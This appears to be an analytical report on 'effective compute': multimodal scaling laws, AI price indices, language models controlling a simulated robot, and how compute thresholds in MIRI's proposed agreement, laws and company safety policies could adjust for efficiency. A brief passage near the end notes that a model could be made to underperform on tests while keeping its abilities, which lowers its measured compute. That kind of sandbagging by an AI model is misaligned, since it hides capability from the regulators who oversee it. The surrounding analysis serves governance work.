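| Text to sound | Preference rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | Dollars per million input tokens |

The word error rate counts the wrong, extra and missing words in a transcript and divides them by the number of words in a correct one, as Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* explains. The preference ratings are Elo ratings, like those that Zheng and colleagues used for game-playing agents. For text, the OECD combines four scores:

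quality = w₁ × general knowledge + w₂ × graduate-level questions + w₃ × user preference + w₄ × novel tasks

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The reasoning coefficient accounts for reasoning tokens that customers pay for but don't see. The OECD defines it as final output tokens divided by all output tokens. That ratio is below 1 and would make reasoning models look cheaper, so the OECD presumably means its inverse.

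The quality measures respond differently to progress. If a speech model halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, its quality score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, an increase of less than 6%. A rescaled preference rating also depends on which models are in the sample. If ratings between 1,000 and 1,200 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best model scores 1. When a model rated 1,300 is added, the previous leader's score falls to 0.67, although its pictures haven't changed.

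*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index had fallen by an average of 80% in two years. The OECD's 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, for text models only. These figures imply that prices fell by factors of about 2.2 and 2.0 a year, respectively. The update also warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI may rise even as the index falls.

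An index for all of AI needs a weight for each modality, ideally its share of spending. The OECD's method note gives no such weights, and spending by modality is hard to observe, so an analyst would have to assume how demand divides between text, images and sound. That assumption can greatly affect the index if, for example, quality-adjusted prices fall by 90% for text, 60% for images and 20% for speech.

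| Weights for text, images and speech | Fall in the combined index | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 86% | 7.1 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 72% | 3.5 |

The combined index averages the logarithms of the price changes. Because it compares this year's pictures with last year's pictures and this year's text with last year's text, it doesn't require a judgment about how many paragraphs a picture is worth. Effective compute can't avoid that judgment by averaging, because an average efficiency gain across modalities describes an industry, and a limit on training requires a figure for one model. A video generator's figure shouldn't change because demand for transcription has grown.

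### Training on text and other modalities together

Researchers can study the relation between modalities more directly by training one network on several of them. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, the largest of these studies by number of models, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on text, captioned images and web documents that mix the two. The models had 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters and took in images but produced only text. Averaged over the three kinds of data, loss fell with compute to the power 0.049, almost the same as the 0.048 reported for the text-only model GPT-3, though the exponents for the individual kinds of data differed more.

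| Text the model has to predict | Exponent | Extra compute for a 10% lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.042 | 12-fold |
| Text in mixed documents | 0.046 | 10-fold |
| Image captions | 0.061 | 6-fold |

The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows why a single multiplier won't work for every modality. Even with a separate multiplier for each modality, a 10% lower loss on captions isn't the same improvement in capability as a 10% lower loss on plain text.

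The exponents also depend on what the model produces. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University trained models that generate images as well as text. The best number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.53 for text and 0.63 for vision. The best ratio of vision data to text data therefore rises with model size, by a factor of 14 from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. A developer who trains one dense model on both has to give it too little vision data or too much text. The exponents were closer in mixture-of-experts models, at 0.59 for text and 0.64 for vision.

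Shukor and colleagues found that caption data and text data should grow at almost the same rate. The most likely reason is that their models only had to describe images, while Tong and colleagues' models had to generate them. A regression would therefore need separate variables for image input and image output instead of a single "vision" characteristic.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, added audio. They carried out 268 experiments on mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion total parameters and fitted a separate law to the loss for each modality:

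loss = E + A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

effective parameters = parameters × e^(c × share of other modalities)

effective tokens = tokens × e^(v₁ × h₁ + v₂ × h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the training data from the other two modalities. v₁ is negative if the first of these modalities interferes with learning and positive if it helps. If v₁ for vision's effect on audio were −0.5 and images made up 40% of the data, each audio token would be worth e^(−0.2), or 82%, of what it is worth without images. A negative c means the modalities compete for space in the network. A further term, left out here, reduces the value of repeated data. After about two passes, repeated images and audio had little value.

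Vision interfered strongly with audio, but audio barely affected text or vision. Text and vision interfered with each other. In three further training runs, the law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6% of the measured values. This is the closest existing work to a regression with modality as a characteristic, but it predicts three separate losses instead of a common outcome, and it has no way to convert a lower audio loss into a lower text loss.

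### Whether modalities help or compete

Tong and colleagues found less competition between text and other data. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about as many tokens of images or video. The model with added video predicted web text slightly better than the text-only model, while the one with added images and captions did worse. They attribute the worse result to the captions' wording, which differs from ordinary text, rather than to the images.

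This comparison holds the amount of text fixed, so the mixed models trained on about twice as many tokens. For effective compute, the main result is that the developer used about twice the FLOP, but the model's ability to predict text hardly changed.

In Tong and colleagues' scaling experiments at 10^21 FLOP, a dense mixed model had a lower perplexity on web text than a dense text-only one (13.3 compared with 13.6). With mixture-of-experts models, the text-only one had the lower perplexity (12.0 compared with 12.3). By the rough conversion used for Ling-mini-beta, each gap is equivalent to 25 to 30% of compute.

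Adding text to vision data seems to help much more than the reverse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on 50 billion vision tokens plus 0 to 200 billion text tokens. Every increase in text improved the models' understanding of images, and the images they generated also got better. But the largest mixture had five times as many tokens as the vision-only dataset, so the experiment can't show whether adding text was a better use of compute than adding more images.

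Training on video may matter most for robot-control models. Tong and colleagues found that their models' ability to predict what a camera would see after a given movement came mainly from general training, such as on ordinary video, and needed little navigation data. An analyst who counted only the FLOP spent on robot data would therefore miss much of the compute behind a robot model's skill.

### What a FLOP spent on images buys

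Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, measured how much extra compute a model trained on both text and image-text data needs to predict plain text as well as a text-only model. When image-text data added 30% more tokens, the compute required rose by 16.9%. It would have risen by 30% if the image-text data didn't help the model predict text, so the added data replaced some of the text. The last column of the table gives the text compute saved divided by the compute spent on image-text data.

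| Image-text tokens per text token | Extra compute for the same text loss | Value of a FLOP on image-text data, in text FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 0.37 |

By this measure, a FLOP spent on image-text data is worth half a text FLOP or less, and its value falls as the share of image-text data rises. The fitted equation assumes the penalty is the same at every scale, so it can't show whether this value would change for a frontier model.

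Image-text data also contains words, and these probably account for the whole saving. A later paper, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), kept the words but replaced every image with blank padding. Average loss on plain text changed by less than 0.01%. The pictures did help the models predict the accompanying words, and this benefit grew with compute. With blank padding, the loss on those words was 3.35% higher at about 10^19 FLOP and 8.09% higher at 2.5 × 10^20. The models trained with pictures were also better at some spatial problems posed in words, such as navigation. The value of a FLOP used on pictures therefore depended on the task, and was almost zero for predicting plain text.

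One reason for these differences is that developers choose how many tokens represent a picture. Shukor and colleagues cut each image into 256 patches, while Wu and colleagues allowed up to 1,536 tokens per image in their tests. Processing 1,536 tokens takes at least six times as many FLOP as processing 256, and the extra detail may be irrelevant to the task. Developers also choose the token rate for audio. At the 40 tokens a second that Khandelwal and colleagues used, an hour of speech becomes 144,000 tokens, while a transcript might have 12,000. The audio also records the speaker's voice and tone, which matter for a voice assistant but not for a question about chemistry.

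The usual formula for training compute can also leave out some of the compute. Some models process images with a separate network, called an encoder, before passing the result to the main network. Shukor and colleagues added a term to the formula for the encoder's compute. Tong and colleagues used an encoder already trained by others, so their totals exclude its training compute, much as totals for distilled models exclude the parent model's.

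### Three ways to treat a new modality

A separate scale for each modality avoids undefined values. The analyst picks an early method that could already produce the output, such as an image generator from 2022, trains it at several sizes, and measures newer generators against it. But effective compute is not comparable across scales. Suppose training efficiency triples every year for both text and images, with base dates of 2020 for text and 2023 for images. In 2026, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 7.3 × 10^26 on the text scale and 2.7 × 10^25 on the image scale. The 27-fold difference comes entirely from the base dates. Each scale also misses the gain from the modality's first appearance, just as a price index misses the gain from the introduction of the zip fastener if it adds the product only after launch.

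A model trained on several modalities would have a value on each scale, and the analyst would have to decide how much of its training compute belongs to each. Wu and colleagues assign each token's compute to the token's modality. This rule is clear, but their results show that compute assigned to one modality can improve performance on another.

The second option is to link modalities through tasks that both kinds of model can do, much as Zhu used anchor benchmarks to link old models to new ones. If a voice assistant answers exam questions aloud as well as a text model answers them in writing, the two have the same effective compute for that task. The link covers only the abilities that the task uses. Making a voice assistant sound far more natural, for example, would not raise an estimate based on chemistry questions.

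The third option is to leave new modalities off the scale and report their training compute without adjustment. This is reasonable for a model that only generates images, but harder to justify for one that also writes text, and Khandelwal and colleagues note that frontier systems increasingly train on several modalities from the start. By Wu and colleagues' estimates, a mixed model trained on 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP may predict text only as well as a text-only model trained on 10^24 FLOP. The mixed model's compute-equivalent gain on a text scale would then be 0.86. The developer would appear to have used a worse method, although the extra compute went toward an ability that the scale doesn't measure.

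Separate scales work best for image and speech generators, because people can compare their outputs directly and early versions are still available as a reference. Linking a new model's scale to an existing one is worthwhile only if the shared tasks make up most of the new model's intended use. Robot control is the most promising case for such a link, because general language models now do some of the same tasks as models built for robots.

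### Language models in control of a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and a head camera. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model practises five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes and can earn partial credit.

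In 100 attempts each, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 with 61 full successes, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. The link therefore depends on the tasks of intermediate difficulty.

The test shows that one model can have both a text score and a robot score. If models built only for robots attempted the same ten tasks, an analyst could find the language model that matches each of them. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, already rates both kinds on one scale. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models in the top two places. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points ahead of π0, the best robot model of October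 2024.

Equal robot skill would imply equal effective compute only if robot skill had a stable relation to the capability measured on the text scale. The relation held for a while, and Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings across 21 language models, but the newest models didn't fit the pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, equivalent to about nine times the odds, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher. Also adjusting for a general intelligence index barely changed these gaps. Playground suspects that developers have started to train their models specifically for robots, but its public results aren't enough to confirm this. An analyst who used the old relation to convert GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating into general capability, and then into compute, would overstate its effective compute.

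The result also depends on which robot tasks the test includes. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes another simulated test, RoboColiseum, in which four language models used the same control software. They did much better than dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than Paimon, a dedicated model, at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. A link based on manipulation would therefore give the dedicated models a higher effective compute than one based on instruction following and spatial understanding.

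Some of the skill measured in a robot test may come from a separate controller rather than the language model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. The score then partly reflects the controller's training, so the compute used for that training should count too. Practice and long attempts also use inference compute, which a robot test has to hold fixed for the same reason as a test of reasoning models.

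The humanoid test has no data on how scores rise with training compute. Its models are all recent, and their developers haven't published the training compute for most of them. To estimate that relationship, somebody would have to run the ten tasks on a family of models trained by one method at several known sizes. Older models in such a family might fail every task. A text-only reference model couldn't use the robot's camera without a written description of each scene, and whoever wrote the description would be doing part of the task.

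## Using an adjusted estimate in a training-compute limit

A law limiting training compute needs a single multiplier for each training run, preferably before the run starts, rather than a range such as 2 to 70. A wrong number leads to an unnecessary or missing report under a reporting rule, while under a ban it stops a harmless model or permits a dangerous one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes both a ban and a monitoring rule, so it is a good case for testing what an adjustment would change.

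### The proposed international agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which includes any further training of a model older than the agreement.

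Before a monitored run, a government must give the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can later ask for copies of the partly trained model and can pause the run if the model's capabilities look worrying.

The count covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and is adjusted only for number format. Chips can calculate with numbers of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and the agreement counts either the total operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If equivalence is proportional to bit length, 10^24 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10^24, while 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers still count as 10^24, so developers can't lower their count by using fewer than 16 bits.

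The articles that define FLOP, set the limits and restrict research contain no multiplier for architecture, so the same limits apply to a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same FLOP count. The technical body keeps a list of approved techniques, and inspectors check that every run above 10^22 FLOP uses only those, so an architecture is either allowed or forbidden regardless of its efficiency.

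To allow for algorithmic progress, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses the estimate that training efficiency roughly triples each year and assumes that the agreement would take effect in one to two years. By then, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved at the time of writing. MIRI therefore set the limit below the compute of two near-frontier models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

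This margin is small. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match gpt-oss-120b within the limit after about 18 months. At Scher's separate median estimate of 16-fold a year, it would take about 7 months. MIRI doesn't consider these models dangerous in the relevant sense, so reaching their level would not defeat the agreement. But MIRI acknowledges that the limit is a gamble that nobody can train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement starts.

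After that date, the agreement relies on a ban on research that would make training more efficient. Without it, the clusters that inspectors have to find would shrink by a factor of three each year. The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored, and after three years of threefold gains, a single H100 could do the work of 16. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The ban is meant to stop efficiency from rising, which would make it unnecessary to keep measuring it.

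The agreement's lower limit on post-training is the closest it comes to adjusting for reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, used a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. If pretraining took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3, the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23, six times the post-training limit. Scher and colleagues meant this limit for older models whose weights are already public, although the draft agreement's wording covers post-training of any model.

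### What existing laws count

Existing laws use compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny, not to ban them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the state later passed SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. None of these rules multiplies the operation count by an efficiency factor.

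The limits also differ in what they count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates include only the final pretraining run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by other models). Biden's order included post-training but not synthetic data. SB 1047 would have treated a model as new if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

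These choices can matter as much as an architecture's multiplier. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pretraining budget. Distillation can make a much larger difference. If a developer trains a small model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a parent model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the parent's training makes the total nine times as large. MIRI's agreement lets people keep using older models, and its definition of a training run doesn't mention a parent's compute.

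In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and rarely more than 14%. That advice is out of date for models trained to reason, some of which use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to reflect algorithmic improvements or "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler point out that a better algorithm increases the capability a developer gets from each FLOP, while a better chip only makes each FLOP cheaper. A better chip may bring more developers above the threshold, but it doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

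### Converting the limit to effective compute

Suppose MIRI's limit were 10^24 effective FLOP, measured against a dense model without reasoning training. The actual compute a developer could use would be

permitted FLOP = 10^24 / (mixture-of-experts multiplier × reasoning multiplier)

The next table uses multipliers of 2 for mildly sparse mixture-of-experts models and 7 for very sparse ones. For the gain from reasoning training, it uses 1 as the lowest estimate and 10 as the central estimate. The last column shows how long the permitted run would take on 16 H100s, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP.

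| Mixture-of-experts multiplier | Reasoning multiplier | Combined multiplier | Permitted FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 × 10^23 | 365 days |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 104 days |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 × 10^22 | 37 days |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 10 days |

The permitted compute differs 35-fold between the first row and the last. In the last row, the ban begins just above the level where monitoring starts. Anyone with 16 H100s, a number the agreement leaves unmonitored, could exceed the limit in less than two weeks. If the monitoring threshold were also in effective FLOP, it would fall to 1.4 × 10^20 actual FLOP, which the same chips could perform in about two and a half hours. MIRI set that threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

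Multiplying the two gains assumes that they don't interact. If they partly overlap, as improvements did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the combined multiplier might be 30 instead of 70, and the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If they reinforce each other and the multiplier is 150, the limit would be 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold.

The choice of reference also affects how strict the limit is. MIRI set its limit of 10^24 FLOP by looking at DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. All three are mixture-of-experts models, and the last two are also reasoning-trained, so the limit already accounts for the methods of 2025. Measuring compute against a dense reference without changing the number would make the limit up to 70 times stricter for such models, even though they would be no more dangerous. To keep the original strictness for a model with a multiplier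 of 70, the limit would have to be 7 × 10^25 effective FLOP.

The simpler solution is to use the methods of 2025 as the reference, so that models built with them have a multiplier of 1. Only later architectures would need an adjustment. Monitored runs could not use a later architecture until the technical body added it to the list of approved techniques, and the body could set its multiplier at the same time.

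### Arguments over effective compute in rules

The argument for effective compute is that a sum of FLOP can miss a large improvement. Ho and Berg estimated a ninefold gain for o1, but according to Epoch AI, o1's reasoning training probably added less than 10% to GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler think effective compute correlates better with risk than training compute does, and they expect an effective-compute threshold to need updating less often.

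They rate effective compute lower than FLOP for ease of measurement and resistance to cheating. A developer can reduce a model's measured effective compute by making the model underperform on the tests while keeping its abilities, but reducing the FLOP generally produces a weaker model. A regulator may need proprietary information to check an effective-compute figure, and publishing the figure would show competitors how efficient the developer's methods are.

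An estimate based on test scores is available only after training, when it may be impossible to contain a dangerous model. For the same reason, MIRI proposes limiting FLOP instead of capabilities. An estimate based on a model's characteristics is available earlier, but it doesn't account for any characteristic missing from the regression.

According to Epoch AI, existing rules miss the compute that developers use to train parent models for distillation, filter data and build the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. The developer of Kimi K2 also used models to generate whole training environments, with tasks and grading rules. A score-based estimate automatically includes whatever these methods add to a model's performance. A characteristics-based estimate needs a separate term for each method, and researchers don't yet know how the methods interact. For this reason,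 Epoch AI doubts that regulators can fix the problem simply by lowering the FLOP threshold from time to time.

Neither kind of estimate fully covers improvements made after training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by giving them access to tools. A training limit based on the model alone would miss that improvement.

An effective-compute limit would also cover smaller developers as efficiency improves. With threefold annual gains, 10^24 effective FLOP would correspond to 3.7 × 10^22 actual FLOP after three years. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so a run at the new limit would cost about $37,000 even if chips became no cheaper. Heim and Koessler think the burden on start-ups and academics can be a reason to raise a threshold instead of lowering it. This argument applies well to a reporting rule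 but poorly to a ban on catastrophic capabilities, because a low training cost does not make a dangerous model safer.

### Effective compute in company safety policies

Heim and Koessler considered effective compute most suitable for use inside companies, which have the necessary data. They cited early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that used it to decide when to test a model.

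Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full safety assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. A K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic called measuring effective compute "an open research question". The policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of eliciting a model's capabilities. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no metric for their effect, so the policy's effective-compute figure didn't cover much of what reasoning training adds.

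An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests to include a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions for such a buffer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, mainly because one company can't control the risk from its competitors, so the change doesn't prove that the metric failed. Still, Anthropic had not found a reliable way to measure gains from post-training even with full access to its own models, and an outside regulator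 would find it harder.

Other companies also have policies that don't depend on compute alone. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm.

### Acting on an uncertain multiplier

A regulator who still wants to account for architecture has at least four options.

| Approach | What the developer must disclose | When the number is available | Main risk |
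|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | Architecture, share of active parameters, planned FLOP for each training stage, token budget per answer | Before the run | Permits runs above the intended limit |
| Cautious bound | The same, plus any test results that could narrow the range | Before the run | Blocks runs far below the intended limit |
| Provisional value, then test runs | Architecture at first, then small models or the code and data to train them | A default immediately, a measured value after the tests | A small test may not predict the full run |
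| Unadjusted limit with capability tests | FLOP estimate, then access to the model | The count before the run, test results during and after it | A dangerous model may exist before anyone tests it |

Suppose regulators estimate a new architecture's multiplier at 7, with a plausible range from 2 to 25, and the limit is 10^24 effective FLOP. Under the central estimate, a developer could use up to 1.4 × 10^23 actual FLOP. If the true multiplier is 25, a run of that size would use 3.6 × 10^24 effective FLOP, 3.6 times the limit.

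Errors in the official multipliers would not average out, because developers choose their architectures. A developer who finds in small private tests that a design is better than its official multiplier implies has good reason to adopt it. The designs in use would therefore tend to be those whose multipliers were too low. This makes a central estimate of the multiplier a poor basis for a ban, though it may be acceptable in a reporting rule.

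The cautious bound assumes a multiplier of 25 and permits only 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the true multiplier is 2, the developer can use just 8% of the intended effective compute. But the bound gives developers a reason to share evidence, since a narrower range would increase their allowance. Heim and Koessler suggest a similar margin, about a factor of 10, for future improvements in post-training. The bound's reliability depends on the data used to set it, and there may be no data for a completely new architecture.

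Regulators could assign a provisional multiplier of 25 to every unfamiliar design and replace it once they had tested the design against the reference method. Testing would be cheap at MIRI's limit. Dense reference models trained on 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would together cost little more than $1 million at MIRI's price. At the same price, a dense counterpart to the 10^25 FLOP mixture-of-experts model discussed earlier would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $150 million.

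With those reference models available, a test model trained on 10^22 FLOP using a design with a sevenfold gain would match a dense model trained on 7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is within the range of the reference curve, so the regulator would only have to extrapolate the new design's gain from 10^22 to about 10^23 FLOP. Tests of reasoning-trained models would also need a fixed inference budget. A developer could still cheat by tuning the test model badly, so the regulator should run the tests or supervise them closely.

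Heim and Koessler favour a version of the last option, with a plain FLOP count as the first filter and capability tests afterwards. MIRI's agreement already has most of what this requires. Its monitoring threshold is a hundredth of its 10^24 FLOP ban, so an unmonitored run can exceed 10^24 effective FLOP only if its multiplier is above 100. With a multiplier of 70, the largest unmonitored run would reach 7 × 10^23. The gap between the two thresholds therefore covers most of the uncertainty about architecture without anyone having to estimate a multiplier. But if efficiency kept tripling each year, a multiplier of 70 would pass 100 in about four months.

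Reasoning training usually comes last, so the tests would need to allow for a copy taken during pretraining looking weaker than the finished model. Inspectors could give the copy a short course of reinforcement learning before testing it, and could use the estimated multiplier to decide how early and how often to test. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of three, they would test too early or too late. A ban based on the same estimate would stop a permissible run or allow one at three times the limit.
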